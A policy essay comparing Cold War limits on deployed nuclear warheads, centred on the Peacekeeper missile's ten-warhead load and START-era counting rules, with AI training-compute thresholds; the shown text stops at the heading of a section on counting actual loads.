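# Limits on deployed warheads and limits on AI: what the Peacekeeper missile's cap of ten suggests for AI capability thresholds

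## Missiles with several warheads and the computation behind AI models

For half a century the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, signed agreements limiting their long-range nuclear weapons. The earliest limited hardware, such as missile silos. Later ones also limited the warheads on the missiles, and many missiles had room for more warheads than they held. According to *MX Missile*, a 1981 description by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the American Peacekeeper had room for eleven warheads of the type it carried. It went into service with ten. Governments that want to limit artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. They worry about what an AI system can do, which is hard to measure, so their rules tend to count something easier, such as the amount of computing used to build it.

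### What a missile carries

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, is a land-based ballistic missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometers. This definition comes from the U.S. Department of State's *Terms and Their Definitions*, an annex to the 1991 START treaty. "Ballistic" means that the engines burn only at the start of the flight, after which the missile coasts like a thrown stone. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles work the same way. Arms controllers call both kinds of missile, along with heavy bombers, "delivery vehicles".

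*The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) divides an ICBM into a rocket, a guidance system and a payload of one or more reentry vehicles. A reentry vehicle is the cone that carries one nuclear warhead back through the atmosphere, which it enters at about 7,000 meters per second. The START annex, however, defines "warhead" as "a unit of account" that counts toward a country's total. A treaty could therefore count a missile as having more or fewer warheads than the number of reentry vehicles it actually carried.

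When one missile carries several reentry vehicles and can aim each at its own target, engineers call them multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. The part that makes this possible is a small final stage, the post-boost vehicle or "bus". *Booster Characteristics*, a chapter of a 1984 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, follows a flight second by second, using the Peacekeeper's performance:

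- Steam pressure pushes the missile out of its canister, and the first stage ignites. It burns for about 55 seconds, to an altitude of 22 kilometers.
- The second stage burns for another 55 seconds, to 82 kilometers, and the third for 60 seconds, to about 200 kilometers. Three minutes after launch only the bus and its ten reentry vehicles are left, already in free fall toward the other country.
- For the next 500 seconds or so the bus fires small thrusters to adjust its path, releases one reentry vehicle, adjusts again and releases the next. Each one leaves on a slightly different trajectory and so comes down on a different target.
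- The reentry vehicles, which have no engines, coast over the top of the arc and reach the upper atmosphere a little over two minutes before impact.

The whole flight takes about half an hour. The missile's carrying capacity, the number of reentry vehicles it can carry, depends on the space on the bus and on throw-weight, the total mass (bus included) that the rocket can deliver. Its owner chooses how many to load before launch and can later change that number.

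### Why several warheads on one missile caused alarm

The United States developed MIRVs in the 1960s because its planners had more targets than missiles. *The Case for Re-MIRVing America's ICBMs*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a comparison that Paul Nitze, then deputy secretary of defense, gave Congress in 1967 between a hypothetical missile with a single ten-megaton warhead and one with ten 50-kiloton warheads. The second had a twentieth of the explosive power, but by Nitze's figures it could destroy 1.2 to 1.7 times as many hardened silos and ten times as many airfields. MIRVs were also a cheap way to add warheads, and they could overwhelm a missile defense that had to shoot at each warhead separately. The first American missiles with MIRVs entered service in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years.

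Suppose two countries have equal numbers of missiles in silos, every missile carries *n* warheads, and an attacker aims two warheads at each silo to be reasonably sure of destroying it. To attack every silo on the other side, the attacker must use a fraction 2/*n* of its own missiles.

| Warheads per missile | Share of its missiles the attacker must use | Warheads the defender loses with each silo |
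|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200% (impossible) | 1 |
| 3 | 67% | 3 |
| 10 | 20% | 10 |

With one warhead per missile, striking first leaves the attacker worse off, since it would run out of missiles after attacking half the silos. With ten, one missile threatens five silos, and the attacker keeps four fifths of its force in reserve. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* points out that the extra warheads made a missile better at destroying silos but also made its own silo a more valuable target. In a crisis, each government would know that the other could make the same calculation. A leader who expected an attack would have a reason to launch before losing the missiles, and the other side would have a reason to fear such a launch.

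Real missiles miss and break down, so the trade is never this simple. Bunn and Tsipis analyze the case that most worried American planners around 1980, a Soviet attack on the 1,000 silos of the Minuteman, the main American ICBM. They put the chance that a single accurate Soviet warhead would destroy a silo at 63 percent, if the missile worked perfectly. A second warhead would raise the chance to about 86 percent. Aiming two at each silo would take 2,000 warheads, which at ten per missile would fit on 200 of the large Soviet missiles that American analysts called the SS-18. *Booster Characteristics* lists 308 of those in service.

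Bunn and Tsipis did not believe the alarming estimate. If only 75 percent of the missiles worked, which they considered more plausible, the chance of destroying a silo with two warheads fell to 72 percent. Some errors, such as a wrong map position or an unexpected wind, would push every warhead aimed at the same missile field off target in the same direction, so adding warheads would not average them out. The first explosion over a silo might also destroy the second warhead before it arrived. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that Soviet leaders could not count on destroying much more than half of the American land-based missiles, which made up only about a quarter of American strategic forces.

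So the danger was probably smaller than the simple arithmetic implies, but it still mattered because governments negotiated on the assumption that it was real. *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021) questions the "use them or lose them" argument but grants that it has guided arms control since the first MIRVs appeared. If a first strike is tempting because each missile carries several warheads, counting only missiles misses most of the problem.

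### The treaties

Five agreements did most to shape the limits on long-range weapons. The Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for such agreements, gives these dates and terms:

- SALT I, signed 26 May 1972. Its interim agreement on offensive weapons stopped the building of new ICBM silos, at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and capped launch tubes on submarines. It put no limit on warheads.
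- SALT II, signed 18 June 1979. It allowed each side 2,250 delivery vehicles. The Senate never approved it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both countries observed its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022).
- START I, signed 31 July 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 delivery vehicles and to 6,000 warheads as counted under the treaty's own rules. It expired on 5 December 2009.
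- START II, signed 3 January 1993. It would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one. It never took effect.
- New START, signed 8 April 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026.

Over those four decades, the limits shifted from counting silos toward counting warheads. But START I required the parties to destroy surplus delivery vehicles, not warheads, and START II would have done the same. The parties could store a warhead they removed from a missile and leave its place on the missile empty.

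That empty place became a practical concern when New START lapsed. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Russia had offered to keep to the central limits informally and that the United States did not reply. The day after the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told a disarmament conference that the United States "retains non-deployed nuclear capacity" and could use it if the president directed it to.

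No negotiations on a successor had begun by December 2026. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised only a dialogue on nuclear risks. Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls on those three countries, along with Britain and France, to freeze the size of their forces and pledge not to add warheads to their existing missiles and bombers. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, proposes a cruder promise, under which the United States, Russia and China would each keep no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. All three are already below that number, and countries can count missiles and bombers by satellite, without inspectors on the ground. Lewis accepts that such a promise would not limit the number of warheads.

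### How a large AI model is made and run

AI policy concerns general-purpose models, which write text and code, answer questions and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build them.

An AI model is built on a neural network, a large set of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number for its strength, called a weight or parameter. An algorithm sets the weights during training. The network processes an example and produces an output, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the next output will be a little better. In the first and largest stage, pre-training, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of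 specialized chips, most often graphics processing units (GPUs).

The usual measure of a training run is the amount of arithmetic it takes. One step, such as a multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations. "Compute" can also mean the speed of a chip or the chips themselves, but training compute is a total, like the distance a car has traveled, and doesn't depend on how fast the chips are. A model with more parameters, or one that trains on more data, needs more operations. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,000 years to do that much arithmetic, and a hundred thousand such chips, all running at full speed, would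 need about twelve days.

Pre-training produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is unrefined. Developers then begin post-training, which takes less computing but much more human labor. They may train the model further on examples from one field, or use reinforcement learning, in which an automatic signal rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. For mathematics and programming, the signal can come from checking whether the answer is right. Developers then build the model into a system with software that lets it search the web, keep notes or run programs. A model that uses such tools to pursue a goal over many steps is called an AI agent.

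Inference is the use of a trained model to produce answers. The amount of computation per answer can vary a great deal, because a "reasoning" system writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it replies. Using more compute for inference often improves the answer without changing the model's weights.

For most of the past decade, the large gains in capability came from bigger training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing during use. This complicates any rule based only on pre-training. Two developers could start from base models with the same training compute and end up with systems of quite different ability, and one of them could improve its system a month later without repeating pre-training.

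### Thresholds, caps and the question

The warhead limits in the treaties were caps, which prohibited going above a set number. Most AI rules with a number in them are thresholds, usually on training compute. A developer may cross one but must then take on extra duties, such as testing or reporting.

A limit on warheads or on AI computation can apply to the hardware or to how it is used. For missiles, that means limiting silos or limiting the warheads loaded at a given moment. Limiting loaded warheads leaves a reserve capacity, the difference between what the parties count today and what the same missiles could soon carry. A government that relies on such a limit is betting that the other side won't use this capacity, or that it will notice in time if the other side starts to. The two countries tried this for decades, so there is partial evidence on whether a limit can hold when the hardware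 could exceed it.

The answer carries over less obviously to AI. People fear warheads themselves, and a treaty can count them in whole units. With AI, people fear what a model can do, and chips, parameters and training compute are inputs to the model. For the comparison to work, AI needs a quantity, like the number of warheads on a missile, that an outsider can count, that tracks the danger reasonably well, and that a developer cannot secretly raise after the count.

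## The Peacekeeper: room for eleven warheads, ten deployed

The U.S. Air Force began work on the Peacekeeper in 1971 under the name "Missile, Experimental", or MX. It wanted a missile accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, with enough warheads that a few missiles surviving a Soviet attack could still do great damage. The Peacekeeper was about 21 meters long and weighed about 87 tonnes. Its predecessor, the Minuteman III, carried three warheads.

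Deciding where to put the new missile took years. President Carter planned to move 200 of them among shelters in Nevada and Utah. President Reagan asked for 100, but Congress limited the deployment to 50, which the Air Force placed in old Minuteman silos at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. The first ten became operational on 22 December 1986, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive (2001), and all 50 were in place by the end of 1988.

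### What "room for eleven" means

The number of warheads the Peacekeeper could carry depended on their type. According to *MX Missile*, its final stage could hold twelve Mk 12A reentry vehicles, which the Minuteman III already used, or eleven of an advanced type then in development. In 1981 the plan was to load ten Mk 12As. The Air Force later chose the advanced type, which entered service as the Mk 21 and held a W87 warhead of about 300 kilotons. The deployed missile carried ten of these, which left one place empty. The 1981 plan would have left two.

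Weight is one limit on how many warheads a missile can carry. SALT II counted "penetration aids", such as decoys to confuse a missile defense, as part of a missile's throw-weight. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a missile has a throw-weight of 3,600 kilograms, of which the bus takes 1,200 and the decoys 200. The remaining 2,200 kilograms will hold eleven reentry vehicles of 200 kilograms each, or twelve of 180. Without the decoys, the missile could carry twelve of the 200-kilogram vehicles. The reentry vehicles also have to fit side by side on the bus, so wide ones can fill it before the missile reaches its weight limit.

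Range is the other constraint on how many warheads a missile can carry. CSIS's *LGM-118 Peacekeeper (MX)* gives the missile's range as 9,600 kilometers with ten warheads. An eleventh would have shortened that range, because the same rocket reaches a lower speed with a heavier load. A planner can load more warheads for nearby targets than for distant ones, so a capacity figure is incomplete without a range.

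The negotiators understood that a missile can carry more warheads if each one is lighter. For existing missiles with several reentry vehicles, SALT II banned any reentry vehicle lighter than the lightest one tested on that type. Under START I, the 1991 treaty, most new types of missile would count as carrying at least the number of light reentry vehicles that 40 percent of their throw-weight could hold, according to the text in FAS's *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The invented missile above, with 200-kilogram reentry vehicles, would count as carrying at least seven, even if its owner had tested it with three.

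This explains most of the disagreement among published figures. CSIS gives a maximum of twelve but lists the payload as ten Mk 21s. The maximum is twelve for the Mk 12A, which never went into service on the Peacekeeper, and eleven for the Mk 21. Sources also differ on which treaty kept the load at ten. *MX Missile* names SALT II, and CSIS names START I. Both treaties limited this missile to ten warheads, so the disagreement is about dates.

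### Where ten came from

SALT II banned new types of ICBM, with one exception for each country. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* gives the full text. Under Article IV(9), each side could test and deploy one new "light" ICBM, meaning one no heavier, in launch-weight or throw-weight, than the heaviest light missile then deployed, the Soviet SS-19. The United States wanted this exception for the MX. The next three paragraphs limited reentry vehicles:

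- Article IV(10) covered ICBMs that had already flown by 1 May 1979. Neither side could test or deploy one with more reentry vehicles than the most it had tested on that type by then.
- Article IV(11) covered the one new ICBM. It could carry no more than the most that either side had tested on any ICBM by the same date, "that is, ten".
- Article IV(12) applied the same rule to submarine missiles, where the highest number was fourteen.

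The two governments attached a list of the tested maximums:

| Missile | Country | Based on | Most reentry vehicles tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | United States | Land | 7 |
| SS-17 | Soviet Union | Land | 4 |
| SS-19 | Soviet Union | Land | 6 |
| SS-18 | Soviet Union | Land | 10 |
| Poseidon C-3 | United States | Submarines | 14 |
| Trident C-4 | United States | Submarines | 7 |
| SS-N-18 | Soviet Union | Submarines | 7 |

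The limit on the new American missile was therefore ten warheads, the number tested on the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile. Ten was a maximum, and a country could not deploy that many without testing the missile with ten. A further agreed statement limited each new type to the most reentry vehicles its owner had tested on it by the twenty-fifth launch, or by the last launch before deployment if that came first.

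Even the Soviet figure of ten was open to argument, because Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* reported in 1980 that the Soviet Union had tested the SS-18 for the release of fourteen warheads. A bus can simulate releasing a warhead, and SALT II counted simulated releases in later tests too. The Minuteman III raised a different problem because the United States had tested it with seven reentry vehicles but deployed it with three. The United States promised to stay at three for as long as the treaty lasted.

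The United States proposed the limit of ten. The *Editorial Note* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian reproduces what Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in Geneva on 12 July 1978. The Soviet Union had offered to exempt one new ICBM per side if it carried a single warhead. Vance objected that this suited Soviet plans and would leave the United States with no new missile. He wanted each side to be free to put up to ten warheads on its exempted missile, which he called "the maximum number tested to date on an ICBM on either side". The next day Gromyko agreed that limiting warheads per missile was a sound principle, but tied it to American concessions on other issues, including the Soviet Backfire bomber and the number of cruise missiles each aircraft could carry.

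The limit of ten matched the existing maximum and left room for the missile the United States wanted to build. Nobody in this exchange based it on a judgment about how many warheads make a missile dangerous. A limit set this way can keep the worst existing case from getting worse, and Vance valued it for that reason. But it doesn't remove the existing danger that a fifth of one side's missiles could threaten all of the other side's silos.

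SALT II also allowed the total number of warheads to grow. It permitted each side 820 launchers for ICBMs with several warheads, more than either had in 1979. Reagan (1986), in *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, complained that Soviet ballistic missile warheads had risen from about 7,000 to over 9,000 since the signing, while the number of launchers stayed within the limits.

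### Whether a treaty required ten

No treaty in force limited the Peacekeeper to ten warheads during its first eight years in service, although treaty limits are the usual explanation for the empty eleventh place.

SALT II was to take effect when the two countries exchanged instruments of ratification, and to last only until 31 December 1985. Neither country ratified it, and *MX Missile* accordingly uses the conditional, stating that SALT II "would limit" the number of warheads to ten. Signing a treaty does create a weaker duty under international law not to defeat its purpose while ratification is pending. In practice, the limit held mainly because of American policy. In 1982 Reagan decided not to "undercut" the agreement as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. The Air Force began test flights in 1983, while that policy was in effect.

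On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that American decisions about nuclear forces would no longer follow SALT standards. He accused the Soviet Union of several violations, including deploying the SS-25, which he counted as a second new ICBM when Article IV of SALT II allowed only one. The United States would stay technically within the limits only until it equipped its 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles.

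Poindexter's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* laid out the plan for that bomber in November 1986, and the step took effect on the 28th. It broke the combined limit of 1,320 on missiles with several warheads and bombers with cruise missiles, as an earlier internal note in the records of the Office of the Historian confirms. This ended American observance of SALT II, although it had nothing to do with how many warheads one missile could carry. The first Peacekeepers became operational 24 days later. By then the treaty had passed its expiry date, and any duty that came from signing it had also lapsed.

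START I, the next treaty to set a number, entered into force on 5 December 1994. That date is inferred from the deadline for its final limits, which came seven years later. The Arms Control Association's *Last Minuteman III Missile Silo Destroyed* gives the deadline as 5 December, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation dates full implementation to 2001. The treaty banned ballistic missiles with more than ten warheads and tests of any missile with more warheads than its established number. The Peacekeeper was therefore legally limited to ten warheads from December 1994 until its retirement nearly eleven years later, so CSIS's explanation is right for a little over half of the missile's time in service.

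Two political commitments partly filled the gap before 1994. When Reagan gave up SALT II, he pledged that the United States would not deploy more strategic ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union, provided the threat did not change significantly. American delegates repeated this to their Soviet counterparts in July 1986, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. But the pledge limited only the national total, so the United States could have put an eleventh warhead on every Peacekeeper and, if necessary, taken fifty off its submarines.

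A joint statement by Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, published by the Reagan Library (1987), instructed the START negotiators to "proceed from the assumption" that each existing missile type carried a stated number of warheads. It listed ten for the Peacekeeper and ten for the SS-18. If either side changed the number for a type, it was to tell the other in advance. Moving the Peacekeeper to eleven warheads in 1988 would have complicated the talks, but it would not have broken any treaty.

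### Why the Air Force stayed at ten anyway

Neither Reagan's statement nor Poindexter's memorandum mentions how many warheads a Peacekeeper should carry, so the reasons for keeping it at ten have to be inferred. Most likely, the program had already been planned around that number. Ten was the planned load in 1981, when the United States still expected to stay within SALT II's limits, and the flight tests and warhead orders followed that plan. Reagan remarked in May 1986 that American military planning would need time to move out from under "the shadow of previous assumptions". He was talking about forces in general, but the remark fits this case well. If this is right, SALT II held the Peacekeeper to ten by shaping the plans years earlier rather than by binding anyone in 1986, and nobody had a strong enough reason to change those plans.

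The supply of warheads soon made it harder to add an eleventh to each missile. The Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that the original plan was for more than 1,000 W87s, ten for each of 100 missiles. After the cut to 50 missiles, production ended in December 1988 with 525. Loading eleven on every missile would have taken 550, not counting spares, so from 1989 on the United States would have had to make more warheads or use a different type. The shortage cannot explain the original choice of ten, since the size of the order followed from that plan.

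The United States would also have been at a disadvantage if both countries had gone past ten warheads per missile. It had 50 Peacekeepers and the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s, so one more warhead on each missile would have added 50 American warheads and 308 Soviet ones. This assumes the SS-18 could carry an eleventh, as the report of fourteen releases suggested it might. Any American planner could have made this calculation, but there is no direct evidence that it decided the matter.

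Reagan, meanwhile, was still asking Congress for the second fifty missiles, which would have carried 500 warheads. Putting an eleventh warhead on each of the first fifty would have added only 50, while reducing the missiles' range somewhat and causing a diplomatic quarrel.

### How much the empty place was worth

The Air Force deployed fifty Peacekeepers with ten warheads each, for a total of 500. With eleven each they would have carried 550, so about 9 percent of the capacity was unused. At two warheads per silo, the deployed force could have attacked 250 silos, and a fully loaded one 275. At the same rate, an attacker with as many missiles as its opponent has silos would need 20 percent of its missiles to attack every silo if each missile carried ten warheads, and only slightly fewer, 18 percent, if each carried eleven.

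The Peacekeeper shows that a missile can carry more warheads than its owner loads, but it is weak evidence that a limit can hold when a lot is at stake, because the United States gave up very little by staying at ten. Several other missiles later had far more empty places, so they are a harder test. Congress limited the number of missiles by refusing to pay for the second fifty Peacekeepers, which kept ten times as many warheads out of silos as the limit of ten per missile did.

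### Retirement and the reuse of the warheads

CSIS and F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *Martin Marietta LGM-118A Peacekeeper* both connect the missile's retirement with START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but never took effect. START II may well have influenced the decision, much as SALT II influenced the missile's warhead load. But Boese, in *New Life for the MX Missile?*, written during the retirement, reports that the Bush administration was removing all 50 missiles to help meet the binding Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002, which limited deployed strategic warheads. The last Peacekeeper went out of service on 19 September 2005.

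Some of the rockets later launched satellites, but the warheads stayed in the arsenal. According to Arms Control Today's *United States Retires MX Missile*, a spokesperson for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, said the W87 would replace the older W62 on the Minuteman III. FAS's *Pentagon Misses Warhead Retirement Deadline* describes the W62 as the oldest and least safe warhead in the stockpile and gives its yield as 170 kilotons, compared with 310 for the W87. After a one-for-one replacement, a Minuteman III still counted as carrying the same number of warheads, though each was nearly twice as powerful.

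## Counting warheads by launcher, by type and by actual load

Any limit on nuclear forces needs a counting rule, which sets how much each weapon adds to a country's total. The earliest treaties counted launchers (the silos and submarine tubes that hold missiles), not warheads. START I assigned the same number of warheads to every missile of a given type. New START counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile. Switching between these last two rules can change the total for the same set of missiles by a factor of two.

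The table below compares the rules using an invented force of 50 Peacekeepers, 400 Minuteman IIIs and 240 Trident IIs, the missile on American submarines. The "attributed" column uses the numbers that START I assigned.

| Missile | Number | Warheads loaded | Warheads attributed | Full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacekeeper | 50 | 500 (10 each) | 500 (10 each) | 550 (11 each) |
| Minuteman III | 400 | 400 (1 each) | 1,200 (3 each) | 1,200 (3 each) |
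| Trident II | 240 | 960 (4 each) | 1,920 (8 each) | 1,920 (8 each) |
| Total | 690 | 1,860 | 3,620 | 3,670 |

*The “New START” Agreement* (Ford 2010) cites reports that the Trident II can carry ten or more warheads, so eight is a cautious figure for its capacity. Apart from the Peacekeepers, the force looks much like the real American one late in the life of New START. US State Department data for March 2019 list 398 Minuteman IIIs, 209 Trident IIs and 1,365 counted warheads on 656 missiles and bombers. If every Minuteman III carried one warhead and every bomber counted as one, the Tridents carried about 4.4 each.

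### Counting launchers

SALT I counted launchers because satellites could photograph them. Satellites could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, and according to *New START* (Pifer 2010), they still can't. A silo counted as one launcher whether its missile carried one old warhead or ten new ones, so a government that had reached its limit could keep adding warheads by putting better missiles in the same silos. The invented force has 240 submarine tubes and 450 silos, against an American limit of 1,054 silos. Tripling the warheads on its Minuteman IIIs would not change the number of tubes or silos.

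SALT II still counted launchers, but it set lower limits on the types that worried negotiators most. Within an overall limit of 2,250 delivery vehicles, it allowed each side at most 1,200 launchers of MIRVed missiles, and at most 820 of those on land, according to the treaty text at the American Presidency Project.

The two sides then had to agree on which launchers held MIRVed missiles. The Soviet SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 had each flown both with one warhead and with several, so the Soviet Union could have claimed that any given silo held the single-warhead version. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, SALT II counted every missile of that type as MIRVed. It also counted every launcher of any type that had been tested with such a missile, whatever the launcher held. The same applied to every silo in two Soviet missile fields,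 Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, where silos for different missiles looked much alike. Silos that either side converted later had to look different from the outside.

The type rule made cheating harder, but it clearly miscounted some missiles. All 400 Minuteman IIIs in the invented force count as launchers of MIRVed missiles, although each carries one warhead. A Minuteman III with three warheads counts the same as an SS-18 with ten. The whole force counts as 690 launchers, under a limit of 1,200. SALT II's separate limits on warheads per missile would hold the Peacekeepers at ten each, but the owner could add 1,760 warheads to the other missiles without changing that total.

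### A fixed number for each type

START I limited each side to 6,000 attributed warheads, with no more than 4,900 of them on ballistic missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) describes the method. Each country counted the other's launchers for each type of missile and multiplied by the number of warheads assigned to that type. It assumed that every launcher held a missile, so an empty silo counted the same as a full one.

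Article III(4) of the US State Department's *START Treaty* set the numbers:

- Missile types that already existed got a number from a list attached to the treaty.
- A new type got the highest number of reentry vehicles its owner had tested it with. Simulated releases counted, as they had under SALT II.
- For most new types there was also a minimum, based on 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight.
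- Each reentry vehicle counted as one warhead. The one exception among existing missiles was the old Soviet SS-11, which counted as one even when it carried three, because it could not aim them separately.

The 40 percent rule was meant to stop a country from testing a large missile with two or three warheads and claiming that it could carry no more. The official American commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, explains that modern missiles devote about half of their throw-weight to reentry vehicles and the rest to the bus, its fuel and its guidance. Some Soviet designs were less efficient, so the Soviet Union insisted on 40 percent to avoid being charged for warheads its missiles couldn't lift. The rule didn't automatically apply to missiles with a "fundamentally new" front section. Each side could have two such types, and the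 parties would have to negotiate whether the rule covered them.

The Congressional Research Service states that the number of warheads attributed to most missiles was the most the owner had tested on them. But START I attributed three to the Minuteman III, which had flown with seven. The Poseidon submarine missile had flown with fourteen, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists 192 of them with 1,920 warheads, or ten each. Negotiators bargained over the numbers for existing missiles, which did not always match how many warheads the missiles could carry.

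Once a missile had been assigned a number of warheads, Article V(12) barred its owner from increasing that number. The treaty also banned any missile with more than ten warheads.

START I's method often counted warheads that were not deployed. In July 2009 the treaty attributed more than 5,900 warheads to the United States, which according to Pifer had deployed about 2,200. It attributed almost 3,900 to Russia, which had actually deployed 2,600 or 2,700. A Trident submarine with its 24 missiles removed for an overhaul still counted as carrying 192 warheads. The US State Department data for January 2009 also include 96 launch tubes for the older Trident I missile, with 576 warheads. The number of tubes matches the four submarines, with 24 tubes each, that the Navy had converted to carry conventional cruise missiles.

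Whether this was a fault depends on what the count is meant to measure. The total of 3,620 is a poor measure of the warheads ready to launch on a given day, since the invented force has only 1,860. But it is only 50 below the number its owner could load. The total is also hard to reduce. Without a right to download, taking warheads off the missiles and storing them would not lower it. To lower it by 310, the owner would have to destroy the launchers of 31 Peacekeepers or 39 Trident IIs, and would lose their capacity too.

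### The right to download

START I made one exception. Article III(5) allowed each country to remove warheads from some existing missiles and have the lower number count. Any place emptied this way was a place the owner might fill again, so the negotiators hedged the right with conditions:

- A country could take off no more than 1,250 attributed warheads in total at any one time.
- For the United States, the 1,250 covered the Minuteman III and two other types of its choice. For the Soviet Union it covered the SS-N-18, a submarine missile, and two other types.
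- On those other types, a country could take off no more than 500 warheads at one time, and no more than four from any missile.
- All missiles of one type at the same land base had to have the same attributed number. So did all submarine missiles of one type based on the same ocean.
- When a country downloaded a Minuteman III, or took more than two warheads off any other missile, it had to destroy the platform that held the reentry vehicles and install a new one.
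- Except for the Minuteman III and SS-N-18, downloading also limited future missiles. If a country downloaded one land-based type to six warheads, it could not attribute more than six to any new land-based type. The same applied to submarine missiles.

The treaty did not allow any downloading of the SS-18, the Soviet heavy missile. It halved the number of SS-18s permitted, from 308 to 154, and each remaining missile still counted as ten warheads.

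Destroying the old platform was a weak safeguard on paper, although it would seem to be the strongest one here, because a new platform with room for one warhead cannot take three. According to the official commentary, the treaty never defined the platform, each country decided for itself what to destroy, and there were no measures for verifying the destruction.

The SS-N-18 shows how much each side wanted credit for warheads it had already removed. In 1987 the two countries had agreed to count each missile as carrying seven warheads. Late in 1990 the Soviet Union announced that it had destroyed the seven-warhead front ends and that all its SS-N-18s now carried three warheads, the most the new front ends could hold. The United States accepted the lower number. In exchange, the Soviet Union gave up four warheads of its 1,250 allowance for every deployed SS-N-18, even though it had finished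 the work before the treaty existed.

The United States followed the conditions closely when it downloaded its missiles. According to *To MIRV or Not to MIRV*, the Air Force announced in 2001 that it had reduced 150 Minuteman IIIs at Warren Air Force Base to one warhead each. Later treaty data from the Acronym Institute attribute 1,200 warheads to 500 Minuteman IIIs, the total for 150 missiles with one warhead each and 350 with three. The Trident I went from eight attributed warheads in 2001 to six in 2009. The Navy could remove at most two warheads per missile without having to replace the platforms.

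The invented force could use most of the allowance. Taking two warheads off the count for each Minuteman III uses 800, which leaves 450 for the submarines. Suppose 120 of the 240 Tridents are based on each ocean. All the missiles on one ocean must change together, so the count can fall only in steps of 120, and the remaining 450 allows three steps. The owner could take two warheads off each Atlantic missile and one off each Pacific missile without replacing any Trident platforms. The attributed total would then fall by 1,160 to 2,460, still 600 more than the force carries.

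### A cap on throw-weight

Besides limiting warheads, START I capped the total throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles at 3,600 tonnes. This came closer than any other provision to limiting carrying capacity. A country couldn't meet this cap by removing warheads, because each missile counted for its full throw-weight whatever it carried. In the Acronym Institute's data, the 500 Minuteman IIIs have a combined throw-weight of 575 tonnes, or 1.15 tonnes each. The State Department's figures for 2009 also give 1.15 tonnes each, though the missiles averaged fewer attributed warheads by then.

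The cap was the same for both countries, but only the Soviet Union had to make cuts to meet it. In September 1990 the Soviet Union had 6,626 tonnes of throw-weight and had to give up 46 percent of it. The United States had 2,361 tonnes and could have increased that by half.

Even for the Soviet Union, 3,600 tonnes of throw-weight was a loose limit on warheads. If 40 percent of it went to reentry vehicles of 200 kilograms each, a round number for illustration, the missiles could carry 7,200 of them, while START I allowed only 4,900 warheads on missiles. The invented force is far below the cap. Its Peacekeepers account for 197.5 tonnes and its Minuteman IIIs for 460. Even if each Trident II could throw as much as the much heavier Peacekeeper, the total would be about 1,600 tonnes.

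Neither of the treaties that took effect after START I had a limit on throw-weight.

### How START II would have loosened the rules

START II banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, but the text in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *START II Treaty* also relaxed the rules on downloading, so the ban was not purely a limit on hardware. The treaty would have removed the downloading caps of 1,250 and 500, and nobody would have had to replace a platform.

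One clause of START II allowed a country to take five warheads, instead of four, off each of up to 105 land-based missiles of a single type. The clause makes sense only for the Soviet-built SS-19, which carried six warheads, because removing four would have left two and the treaty permitted one. According to the US Senate's *Senate Executive Report 104-10*, this was a significant American concession in the last weeks of 1992, after new Russian proposals had raised concerns about breakout. The clause let Russia keep 105 of its 170 SS-19s with five empty places on each, 525 in all. According to the official analysis of START II, also published by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States benefited because it could meet the new limits cheaply by removing warheads from its Tridents and Minuteman IIIs.

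Under START II, the invented force would have lost its Peacekeepers, because removing the five warheads allowed would not bring a ten-warhead missile down to one. The Minuteman IIIs would count as one each and the Tridents as four, for a total of 1,360. Those 640 missiles would still have room for 3,120 warheads. START II's framers may well have thought this unused space an acceptable tradeoff for removing the most threatening missiles. But the treaty would have left a larger reserve capacity than START I had allowed.

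### Counting the actual load

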